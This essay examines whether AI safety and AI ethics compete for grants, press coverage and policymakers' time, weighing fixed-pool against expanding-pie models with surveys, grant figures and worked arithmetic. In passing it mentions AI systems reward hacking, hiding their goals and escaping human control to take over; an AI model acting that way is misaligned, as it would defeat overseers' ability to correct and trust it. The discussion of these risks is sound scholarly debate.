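# Do AI Safety and AI Ethics Compete for Money and Attention? The Fixed-Pool and Expanding-Pie Models

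## AI safety, AI ethics and the resources they might compete for

AI safety and AI ethics are neighbouring fields of research and advocacy about the harm that artificial intelligence can do. AI safety focuses mainly on catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AI ethics focuses mainly on present or near-term harms, such as bias, surveillance, labour abuse and loss of rights. Each name also covers the organisations that do the work.

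People in AI safety and AI ethics want more money, public attention and time from policymakers, and for about a decade some of them have argued that one field gets these things at the other's expense. There are three models of how the fields affect each other. In the fixed-pool model, the total resources available to the two fields do not grow when one becomes more prominent, so whatever one gains, the other loses. In the expanding-pie model, one field's prominence increases the total enough that the other gains too. In the separate-funders model, the two fields draw on different sources, so a gain for one has little effect on the other. One model could be right about foundation grants and another about newspaper coverage.

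### What each field works on

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, described the difference between the two fields as mostly one of emphasis. Safety researchers concentrate on what happens once AI systems become capable enough to rival humanity for control, and on how to keep a system with the wrong goals from taking over. Ethics researchers concentrate on issues raised by today's technology: discriminatory automated decisions, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property, and AI's energy use.

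AI safety and AI ethics grew out of different intellectual traditions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned their worry into an engineering agenda. That agenda included reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its measure of success, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. Ethics comes from critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to suspect that the system has absorbed an old injustice and now applies it at scale.

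Typical safety organisations are the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, along with teams inside AI companies that work on alignment (getting a system's goals to match what people want). Typical ethics organisations are the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute. Ethics also has two academic conferences, FAccT and AIES. To compare the fields in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) took 1,775 ethics papers from those two conferences. They found no equivalent venue for safety, so they added papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection.

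Even so, the two fields' subject matter overlaps a good deal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both work on explaining models' behaviour, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. They often study different aspects of the same problem. When the data a system meets in use drift away from its training data, for example, safety researchers study whether its performance degrades, and ethics researchers study whether it stays fair. The fields meet most directly over whose values a system should follow, since the safety technique of training a model on human preferences raises the ethical question of which humans' preferences to use.

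### The resources in dispute

Grants are the most obvious resource for which AI safety and AI ethics might compete. A foundation's trustees typically set a yearly budget and give part of it to technology. Within that part, money given to a laboratory studying deceptive models is unavailable for an audit of facial recognition. The constraint loosens if the trustees enlarge the technology budget or a new donor arrives. Researchers clearly feel short of money. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from across safety and ethics about what kept them from running studies with human subjects. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of funding averaged 2.3, behind only lack of time at 2.6, and the disciplines did not differ significantly. One interviewee could not run a fully developed study, estimated to cost $300,000, after losing a major grant. These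 findings do not show whether the money missing from one field went to the other.

Public attention is scarce because newspapers have limited space and readers have limited time. Political scientists call the process by which some issues win that space "agenda-setting". *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) starts from the classic finding that news media influence what people think about much more than what they conclude. But a limit on total attention does not fix the amount that goes to AI. A week of headlines about extinction could displace stories about algorithmic bias or stories about an unrelated topic, such as pensions.

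Officials' time is more obviously limited, since a minister can attend only so many meetings and a parliamentary committee has only so many hearing days. Agency mandates, the tasks that a law or an executive order assigns to a public body, are not used up in this way, but legislators seldom reopen them, so a topic they leave out may stay out for years. Researchers' careers are also a limited resource, because a graduate student who takes up one field is mostly unavailable to the other.

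### What it means to say that one field distracts from the other

Salience is how prominent an issue is to the public, donors or officials at a given time. Extinction risk from AI was far more salient in June 2023 than two years earlier. A shared funder is a donor, agency or company that supports, or could support, both fields from one budget, such as a government research council that accepts proposals on both hiring algorithms and loss of control. Two causes are substitutes when more support for one leads to less for the other, as when a foundation has room for only one AI programme. They are complements when more support for one leads to more for the other, as when an official alarmed by extinction risk hires a team of AI specialists who then look into benefit fraud algorithms too. Crowding out occurs when a rise in support for one cause reduces support for another, as when a donor cancels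 a grant to an ethics group to pay for a safety group.

The distinction between share (a fraction of the total) and level (the absolute amount) causes the most confusion. Suppose a shared funder spends $10 million on AI in 2022, with $6 million going to ethics and $4 million to safety. Extinction risk then becomes front-page news, and in 2024 the funder spends $20 million, with $9 million going to ethics and $11 million to safety. Ethics' share has fallen from 60% to 45%, while its level has risen by half. An ethics advocate can truthfully cite the first change as a loss, and a safety advocate can cite the second as a gain for ethics, but neither change shows whether safety distracted from ethics.

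That is because the distraction argument, the claim that attention to existential risk from AI draws attention or resources away from its present harms, is a claim about cause. It compares what ethics received with what ethics would have received had safety stayed obscure. Nobody can observe the second quantity. Say, for the sake of the example, that it was $12 million, because the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would have pushed the funder to spend more on ethics in any case. The observed change then splits into two parts, in millions of dollars:

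observed change = effect of safety's prominence + change that would have come anyway

(9 − 6) = (9 − 12) + (12 − 6)

In a hypothetical case, annual funding for AI ethics rises from $6 million to $9 million as AI safety becomes prominent. If ethics funding would otherwise have reached $12 million, ethics lost $3 million to crowding out even though its funding grew. If it would otherwise have been $5 million, the same grant records are consistent with safety's prominence having added $4 million to ethics.

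ChatGPT is a common cause here, an outside event that raises resources for both fields and can hide or mimic an effect of one on the other. Similarly, if ethics grants had shrunk after 2023, a change of government or a fall in a foundation's endowment might explain it as well as competition from AI safety would. Häggström described both the fixed-pool possibility and the chance of a spill-over from one field to its neighbour, and concluded that this was an unanswered empirical question.

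### The dispute from 2016 to 2026

*There is a blind spot in AI research*, a commentary by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, made this complaint in *Nature* in October 2016, six years before ChatGPT. It appeared the same week as a White House report on the future of AI, which followed four workshops that Crawford and Calo had helped to organise. Crawford and Calo wrote that hypothetical situations, above all a machine that comes to rule or destroy humanity, had dominated public debate, while hospitals and courts were using systems whose lasting effects on people nobody had an agreed way to assess. They pointed to risk scores used by American judges, which ProPublica had found wrongly flagged black defendants as future offenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants. They asked governments, foundations and corporations to invest much more in studying AI in its social setting.

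So the dispute concerned both attention and money from the beginning. But Crawford and Calo did not estimate how much research the fear of future machines had diverted. They judged three existing responses to AI's social effects insufficient, and two of these, minimal corporate compliance and methods for designing values into products, had little to do with superintelligence.

For some years afterwards, people mostly described the split as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) found a "fuzzy split" of this kind in AI policy. The labels were never good. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) pointed out that writers used them sometimes for how advanced the technology was and sometimes for how soon its effects would arrive, and that both are matters of degree. Häggström later proposed dropping them because many leading experts had come to expect the supposedly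 long-term event within the decade.

Press interest in existential risk from AI had been growing for several years before 2023. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database and found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that mentioned both AI and existential risk, with a clear increase from about 2017. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned of the danger. On 30 May the heads of leading AI companies joined Hinton and hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

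Ethics researchers answered the pause letter within days. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, Gebru and her co-authors on a well-known critique of large language models wrote that the harms "are real and present" and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Many others made the distraction argument in the following months. Häggström, who places his own work mostly on the safety side, had expected the two camps to accuse each other about equally, but he found that calls for ethics researchers to step back were much rarer.

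Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, did not take a side. She shared a statement against AI harms that Gebru had also signed. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, she added that a policy working group she belonged to thought present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserved urgent attention.

The headlines of that spring may overstate how far existential risk took over the news. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of language about danger in the AI coverage it examined rose after ChatGPT, but only from 1.76% to 2.19%, and more of it consisted of vague references to "AI risks" that could belong to either field. Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 Swedish opinion articles about AI and saw a growing emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. The sample is small and comes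 from one country, but the trend is not what we would expect if existential risk had simply displaced short-term concerns.

By 2026, scholars were defining the relationship between the two fields partly in terms of competition. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the term "responsible AI divide" for the fields' continuing struggles over how to allocate scarce resources, including attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding. Yet they found little open conflict in research papers. They had a language model score some 3,500 papers on how far each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns, and 95.4% scored low on both. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side, and ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to do so. The scoring involved judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately with the model until they reviewed its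 reasons, after which agreement improved. Still, an error large enough to overturn a 95% majority is very unlikely. The quarrel happens mostly on social media, at conferences and in the press, which is also where *Measuring the Machine* (2026) located it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include funding in their definition but acknowledge that they did not measure it. They add that private funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main drivers of the most hostile exchanges. *Measuring the Machine* also lists financial interests as one of the causes of the divide. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence" at a conference meant to unite the fields, but this is one person's impression, not budget data.

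Any total for AI safety or AI ethics funding depends on the rule used to classify the work. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers by keyword and found 2,874 that were purely safety, 2,959 purely ethics and only 609 (9.5%) mixed. When they applied the same keywords to authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed. Many grants also fit both labels. For example, AI2050, a programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, supported Kasirzadeh's work on the divide itself, and that grant could be counted under safety, ethics, both or neither.

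## The case that the two compete for a fixed pool

People who hold the fixed-pool model usually start from scarcity rather than funding totals. They argue that a donor, an editor or a minister can take on only so much in a year, and that human extinction is a more gripping subject than a biased hiring tool. They therefore expect AI safety to draw money and attention away from AI ethics. Most of the best-known statements of this view date from 2023 and 2024, although the European group AlgorithmWatch restated it at length in September 2025.

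### The complaint as its holders make it

In June 2023, a few weeks after the heads of AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, by the philosopher Price (2024), quotes their central charge to dispute it. The editors compared warnings about extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine suited technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes their further complaint that a narrow group of executives and technologists had come to dominate the discussion.

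Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, said the same month that a ghost story was hijacking attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. She told the news site Context that the industry risked having too much influence over AI rules, and that meaningful regulation would come from demands by the people most at risk of harm. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, similarly argued in the institute's *AI Isn’t Omnipotent. It’s Janky* that talk of futuristic risks distracts from regulation today, which is what really scares the companies.

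In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that people who call hypothetical existential harms more important than existing ones shift resources and legislators' attention away from the existing ones. She also holds that existing harms can be lethal. In an interview with Strickland, *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, she said that the "x-risk" that concerned her was the risk of being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She included slow deaths from lack of health care, housing and economic opportunity.

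Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, that existential risk makes such good headlines that people give it disproportionate weight, which diverts attention from immediate threats. As evidence of one such threat, they cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. They want people to take existential risk seriously alongside such harms, but object to its dominance. In a shorter piece, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), they add that catastrophising "sells too well" and steers investors towards philosophers who work on future threats. They support the claim about investors only by remarking that many longtermists (people who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority) regard the study of AI as a priority, which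 could be true even if no investor had taken money away from work on bias.

Jecker and colleagues also cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, which fits their argument rather badly. The scientists were evidently still noticing bias in the year of the extinction headlines, since 58% said AI tools could entrench bias in data and 55% thought the tools could make fraud easier. However, the poll is weak evidence either way because it asked about AI in science, where few people would think of extinction.

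In AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp look beyond headlines. They write that longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, receive "outsized resources". They cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed to AI safety research. They also cite its technology policy fellowship, which placed a fellow in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that AI safety had money and access, but they can't settle whether the foundation would otherwise have paid for ethics, or whether Heinrich would otherwise have spent more time on it.

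### How AI safety could take from AI ethics

The simplest mechanism is the yearly grant budget. Suppose a foundation's trustees set aside $10 million for AI in December, and their staff have committed $7 million of it by May. Then the risk of human extinction from AI becomes front-page news, and several good safety proposals arrive. The staff can pay for them only out of the remaining $3 million, and they spend all of it. No money is left when an ethics group's grant comes up for renewal in September, even if everyone at the foundation thinks as highly of the group's work as before.

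Newspapers and legislatures face similar limits. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, describes them as public arenas with a limited "carrying capacity", in which social problems compete for places. In 1992, the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu proposed an explicitly zero-sum theory of agenda-setting, in which an issue gains public attention only at the expense of other issues.

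*The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, appeared in *Noema* magazine in July 2023. Three of the four are AI researchers at Canadian universities, and the fourth is a vice president at Google. The article says that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people also take cues from each other about what to attend to, which leads to a collective focus. These cues would explain why everyone's attention swings towards the same issue at once, which scarcity alone does not.

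This could happen in several steps. An open letter prompts a few front-page stories about extinction, and rival editors assign their own. A legislator's staff see the coverage and put extinction on the agenda of a hearing. A researcher who follows the hearing then writes a grant proposal on the same topic. Each of these people has limited room, so adding one topic pushes out another. Because they copy each other, they tend to push out the same topics. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested experimentally the separate question of whether alarm about extinction also lowers an individual reader's concern about present harms.

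Richards and colleagues also argue that a law designed with superintelligence in mind may be poorly suited to present harms. Limits on open-source releases make sense if the aim is to stop an autonomous system from spreading beyond human control, but they could hamper efforts to make AI more transparent or to prevent monopolies. Such a law could leave ethics advocates worse off even if legislators spent more time on AI than ever.

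Müller and Spielkamp describe another mechanism, which applies to donors who choose by expected value, meaning the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose such a donor believes that the future could hold a quadrillion people, and that a certain safety grant would cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The donor then values the grant at

10¹⁵ people × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000,000 expected lives

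An audit that spares 10,000 people a wrongful benefit cut cannot match that, even if the donor counts each cut as equal to a death. So the donor gives the whole budget to safety until grants there become far less effective. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that when people reason this way, work on present harms and work on long-term safety stop being complementary, though in theory they could inform each other. *A Sleight of Hand* (2024), a commentary on Jecker and colleagues' article, likewise objects to letting abstract benefits for an unlimited number of future people outweigh concrete harms to people alive now.

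The arithmetic is right, given the donor's assumptions, but ethics loses money only if someone who used to fund it, or was about to, adopts this reasoning. A donor who has always reasoned this way was never going to pay for the audit.

### The premises of the distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally, drawing on the *Nature* editorial and on critics quoted in the press. In condensed form, their version runs:

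1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, lets AI companies frame the discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI causes today.

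The argument is valid, so the remaining question is whether its premises are true. For each alleged effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

Investment in generative AI did rise, nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase, and suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. They add that more investment could pay for work on both present and future risks. Their explanation for the increase is plausible, but venture capital for a chatbot company does little for groups that audit chatbots. The point about investment also leaves out part of the *Nature* editors' worry, that alarm would help the companies and weaken the case for regulating them.

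Executives were also prominent in 2023. But academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the extinction statement too, and Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' prominence mostly to the power and money they already had. They also point out that industries have usually played down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. Some executives even make the distraction argument themselves, which is a difficulty for the view that extinction talk is a corporate tactic. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Perhaps some companies gain from talk of extinction and others from dismissing it.

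Swoboda and colleagues offer weaker evidence on whether companies steer discussion towards the future. They note that Google's chief executive called the biased output of the company's Gemini image generator "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. He was responding to a public embarrassment, so the example reveals little about what companies emphasise to legislators. Their other example is an allegation by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. If the allegation is true, the company was suppressing discussion of risk in general, which does not fit the idea that it was promoting one kind of risk to hide another.

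The evidence on legislation is better. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. Politicians who had lost interest in present harms would be unlikely to have acted this way. Still, these are the choices of only two American executives, and we do not know what either would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk. They argue that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, much as climate summits do not dwell on habitat loss.

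The premise linking these effects to distraction is the weakest, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. Swoboda and colleagues still accept that some distraction is possible. A person worried about present harms might prioritise removing biased and toxic material from training data, which a person worried about extinction might consider ineffective. Overall, they judge the distraction argument largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so they are not all neutral, though readers can check their reasoning for themselves.

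A bigger weakness is that their version leaves out scarcity, which is the main point for Richards and colleagues. An argument built on scarcity would be harder to dismiss:

1. At any given time, a funder, newspaper or legislature has a fixed amount of money, space or time.
2. When existential risk becomes more prominent, AI safety receives more of that amount.
3. At least part of the increase comes out of what AI ethics would have received.
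4. Therefore, AI ethics receives less than it would have otherwise.

This version of the argument doesn't assume that executives are scheming, and few people would deny that resources are fixed at a given time. Even Price, who thinks the *Nature* editors were reckless to dismiss existential risk, agrees that time and money are finite and that people have to choose. The argument's claims about where the resources go and where they come from are doubtful.

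### Where the extra attention comes from

Jecker and colleagues show at most that existential risk attracts headlines, which don't necessarily bring funding. People can talk constantly about a threat that seems distant, treat it as a cautionary note, and give it no priority when they pay for practical risk management. If most institutions respond this way, AI safety has gained publicity without matching resources, and it cannot have taken money from ethics if it never received that money.

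This reply works better against claims about money than against claims about attention. Newspaper space is one of the resources in dispute, so an ethics group can lose coverage to a threat that nobody funds. The reply also cannot hold for every institution, given the $336 million that Müller and Spielkamp cite. But Open Philanthropy gave that money because it was firmly convinced of the risk, and a funder that is already convinced does not need headlines to act.

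Even if prominence does bring AI safety more space, that space need not come from AI ethics. Imagine a newspaper that prints 100 stories a week: 10 on AI ethics, 5 on AI safety and 85 on everything else. After an open letter, the editor wants 15 stories on AI safety, so 10 others must go. If the editor cuts all other subjects in proportion, ethics loses about one story and the other nine come from subjects such as sport and politics. If the editor has reserved exactly 15 places for AI, ethics loses all ten. Attention is equally finite in both cases, but ethics loses more in the second because the editor has set a separate limit on AI stories.

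The theories of Hilgartner and Bosk and of Zhu concern competition among public problems in general, so they do not settle which case is typical. The conditions under which two causes draw on the same compartment require some algebra, so they come later.

Critics of the focus on existential risk often argue that it draws money and attention from causes outside AI. Richards and colleagues warn that making extinction a global priority would distract from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises as well as from present AI harms. Jecker and colleagues report that William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that his view favours moving resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. They also quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone would invest in anti-malarial nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". These opportunity costs are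 real and may be grave, but any money diverted from malaria nets to AI safety has not been taken from AI ethics.

Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritising existential risk may impair efforts against known harms, while prioritising known harms does not impair efforts against existential risk. This could not be true of a strictly fixed pool, where any money moved to ethics is taken from safety. The claim makes sense only if work on present harms also protects against extinction, and they believe it does. They expect any path to a rogue superintelligence to pass through checkpoints, such as the automation of weapons or of the whole economy, where people working on nearer problems could intervene.

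Price sees an asymmetry in the opposite direction. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, so people who want to set existential risk aside carry the heavier burden of proof. He compares this to the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when managers overruled engineers' warnings about seals in cold weather. His argument is about how to divide the pool and doesn't address its size. Price thinks scarcity is a reason for the two fields to work together, since overspecialising wastes effort.

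*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) suggests that the two sides disagree about how to allocate resources, and about how far resources are zero-sum, partly because they disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. People who think that risk is negligible will regard any money spent on it as wasted, and may call the spending a distraction without asking whether the money would otherwise have gone to ethics, while people who think the risk is serious will see no distraction even if the money did come from ethics. Grant records could show where the money came from, but they could not settle whether it was well spent.

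### A growing budget is still fixed on the day of the decision

The fixed-pool model can be defended even if total resources grow, because the people who allocate them usually make each decision with the amount they have that day. The trustees in the earlier example might raise their AI budget from $10 million to $20 million the following December, but the extra money wasn't available when the ethics group asked for its renewal in September. If the group has laid off its staff by Christmas, the larger budget may come too late, even though annual totals would show only growth.

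The same goes for legislation. A committee with one hearing left before the summer must choose a subject, even if it could hold more hearings next year. The choice can also have lasting effects. Price quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge AI researchers, warning that current decisions about technology may heavily constrain later ones. A law that omits algorithmic discrimination could leave regulators without powers over it long after legislators have turned their attention back to the issue.

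Shrinking budgets strengthen the case for a fixed pool, because nobody can promise the losing applicant more money next year. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) relies on this kind of reasoning. It welcomes policymakers' move away from existential risk at that year's Paris summit, "in the face of increasingly limited resources", and recommends that they spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks. It also considers it crucial that they understand the existential threat, which presumably takes some of the same time.

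This defence shows that every grant and every hearing uses money or time that could have gone to something else, but not that AI safety's share would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. Two ethics groups that apply to the foundation in September compete with each other just as directly, and a safety proposal might beat a climate project instead of an ethics one. The defence also takes the budget as given, although the trustees had to set it. If the extinction headlines persuaded them to double it, an ethics group that survives until January could find more money available than in a year without those headlines.

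## The case that attention to one brings resources to both

People who hold the expanding-pie model think that trustees often enlarge their AI budget after a scare, as in the last example. In their view, someone who starts to take one danger from AI seriously usually becomes more willing to hear about the others. People who work in AI safety or sympathise with it wrote the best-known statements of this view, in blog posts answering the distraction argument.

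### Why people seldom say this about other causes

In July 2021, the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the *Washington Post* that people should recognise the harms AI already causes and stop worrying about superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021). He objected that nobody says we should ignore the famines climate change could cause by 2100 because it already contributes to wildfires. Some of his readers then offered a better version of Acemoglu's argument, in which public interest in AI is limited and worrying about superintelligence leaves less of it for present harms. Alexander answered them in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021).

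He asked why people almost never argue this way about other issues. Nobody says we should worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality. An article about either problem makes readers more willing to believe that police commit abuses, so publicity for one helps campaigners against the other. Nor does anyone say we should worry about new COVID variants instead of obstruction in Congress. Those subjects are so unrelated that they hardly compete, even though both take up newspaper space.

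So the distraction argument works only if present and future harms from AI are related closely enough to draw on the same interest, but not closely enough for attention to one to increase attention to the other. Alexander looked for other pairs like this, matching nuclear war with the civil war then going on in Ethiopia, and pandemic preparedness with people dying of pneumonia today. Each pair combines a speculative disaster with a smaller present one, and he had never heard anyone treat the two as rivals. He concluded, sarcastically, that the two kinds of AI risk would have to be the only substitutes "in the entire intellectual universe".

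This is a good reason to doubt that AI is a special case, but it only shows what people say, and causes can compete without anyone complaining. Alexander suggests that campaigners may have a gentleman's agreement not to attack each other's causes. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, considered a similar comparison with environmentalism in 2023 and was also unsure about it. People who worry about habitat loss rarely call climate change a distraction, but he thinks that is because hardly any of them doubt climate change, and the few who care only about nearer problems do complain. By contrast, many people who work on AI's present harms doubt that extinction is a real risk.

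Another AI safety researcher later reworked Alexander's comparison, using police incompetence and police corruption. A reader objected that a sceptic would instead compare police corruption with police being possessed by demons. A reformer whose interviewers kept asking about demons would reasonably call the subject a distraction, and would lose interview time whether or not the public became more suspicious of the police.

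### A claim that needed evidence

Grunewald's main point was that only evidence can settle whether the distraction argument is true. He collected statements of it from June to November 2023, including those by Whittaker, Buolamwini and the editors of *Nature*, and found that almost all simply asserted it. The exception was the article by Richards and colleagues, which at least described how the distraction might happen. He also criticized people closer to his own position for saying, without evidence, that there was room for both concerns. He then examined new policies, search data and grants.

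Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI and considers extinction a serious risk, went further in 2025. He argued that worries about AI are usually complements, and that we should presume claims of distraction false unless someone shows otherwise. He reasoned that people who learn a new reason to fear something rarely become less afraid of it for the reasons they already had.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype, has said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks that distraction has happened neither in individuals' opinions nor among the coalitions that lobby for policy. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other despite being unwilling to work together.

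If they are right, one field's prominence could help the other in several ways. Attention could come from subjects other than AI, concern about one AI risk could spread to others, both fields could benefit from the same remedies, and donors could start by funding one field and later fund the other. Each of these depends on different conditions, some much easier to meet than others.

### Attention from outside AI

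An editor who notices that readers like stories about police incompetence will probably commission more stories about police corruption and drop some about property prices. Interest in AI safety could bring coverage to AI ethics in the same way, but only if editors are free to move space between subjects. That is harder at newspapers that give each reporter a fixed beat. In the week of an open letter about extinction, the technology reporter who covers it might otherwise have written about facial recognition. Over a year the editor can hire or reassign people, as newspapers did for Ukraine after Russia's invasion in February 2022. AI ethics could therefore lose coverage at first and gain it later.

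Even if AI as a whole gets more coverage, ethics may not. Suppose a newspaper prints 10 stories a week on AI ethics and 5 on AI safety, and the editor raises the total from 15 to 20. If 12 of the 20 are about safety, ethics falls to 8, although AI coverage has grown by a third. With 12 safety stories, ethics gains only if the total exceeds 22.

So ethics benefits only if the spill-over that Häggström described is large enough. Drawing attention from outside AI can prevent a loss for ethics, but for ethics to gain, editors also need a reason to want more stories about bias.

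### Concern that spreads from one risk to another

Fear of extinction could make people more interested in AI's other harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this intuitive, because a risk as large as extinction could come about in many ways, and thinking about it can lead people to consider many different problems. They also think the risk strengthens the case for regulating AI now.

*We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay addressed to effective altruists, offers a political version of this idea. It argues that the same few AI companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, are the source of whichever harms people worry about, and that the remedy is a coalition strong enough to resist them. This is close to Alexander's police example. Someone who distrusts a company because it might lose control of its systems may also more readily believe that it mistreats the workers who label its data.

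Survey results are consistent with this view but do not establish it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans how concerned they were about eight uses of AI, including a robot recommending their cancer treatment, AI threatening their job, and predictive software leading police to over-police some communities. People who worried about one use tended to worry about the rest. Their answers formed a single scale with an alpha of 0.87, where alpha measures how consistently people answer related questions and usually has a maximum of 1. But a general distrust of technology could produce this pattern without any worry causing another. And since these three examples are all present or near-term harms, they tell us little about whether fear of extinction makes people more concerned about such harms.

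Some messages from AI safety may even work against those from AI ethics. Both kinds of message support regulation, but they describe the technology in nearly opposite ways. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that some ethics papers reject worries about loss of control because deployed systems often lack the abilities those worries assume. A reader who has just learned that AI may soon outsmart humanity could find it harder to believe that a benefits agency's software cannot add up a claimant's income.

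Like headlines, concern adds little to either field's resources unless it leads someone to give money or write to a legislator.

### Remedies that serve both fields

Shared remedies can help both fields even if concern about one does not spread to the other. A legislator who cares only about extinction may vote for audits of AI systems, and the audits may uncover discrimination. Alexander's technical example is interpretability research, which can help people understand how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions and may one day show whether a more capable system is hiding its goals. Roytburg and Miller likewise pair transparency, an aim of ethics researchers, with interpretability, an aim of safety researchers, and accountability with scalable oversight.

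For this to work, the remedy has to cover both fields' risks in practice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields often want different things from remedies with similar names:

| Remedy | What ethics papers tend to want | What safety papers tend to want |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and assessments | Tests for bias, and published documentation of data and models | Risk assessments, and structured arguments that a system is safe |
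| Data transparency | To know whether training data contain copyrighted or abusive material | To know what a model has memorised and how well it generalises |
| Explanations of models | Reasons that an affected person can understand and act on | An account of a model's internal workings, for monitoring and control |
| Governance | Ways to assign liability and hold people to account | Reliable systems throughout their life cycle |

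A prisoner refused parole needs to know which facts in the file counted against release in order to challenge them. A map of the model's internal circuits would not show this, even if the same grant programme paid for both kinds of research. Some safety techniques also have little overlap with ethics work. None of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as combining the two fields' concerns dealt with robustness against adversarial attacks, compared with about a fifth of the papers that stayed within one field.

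Incident reporting could go wrong in the same way. A law might require companies to report only AI incidents that kill at least 50 people or cost at least $1 billion. It would create an agency, a database and a staff of investigators, which an ethics group might welcome. But the database would never record a family that wrongly lost its housing benefit. Ethics work would benefit from this system, built for safety, only if legislators later lowered the threshold instead of considering the subject closed.

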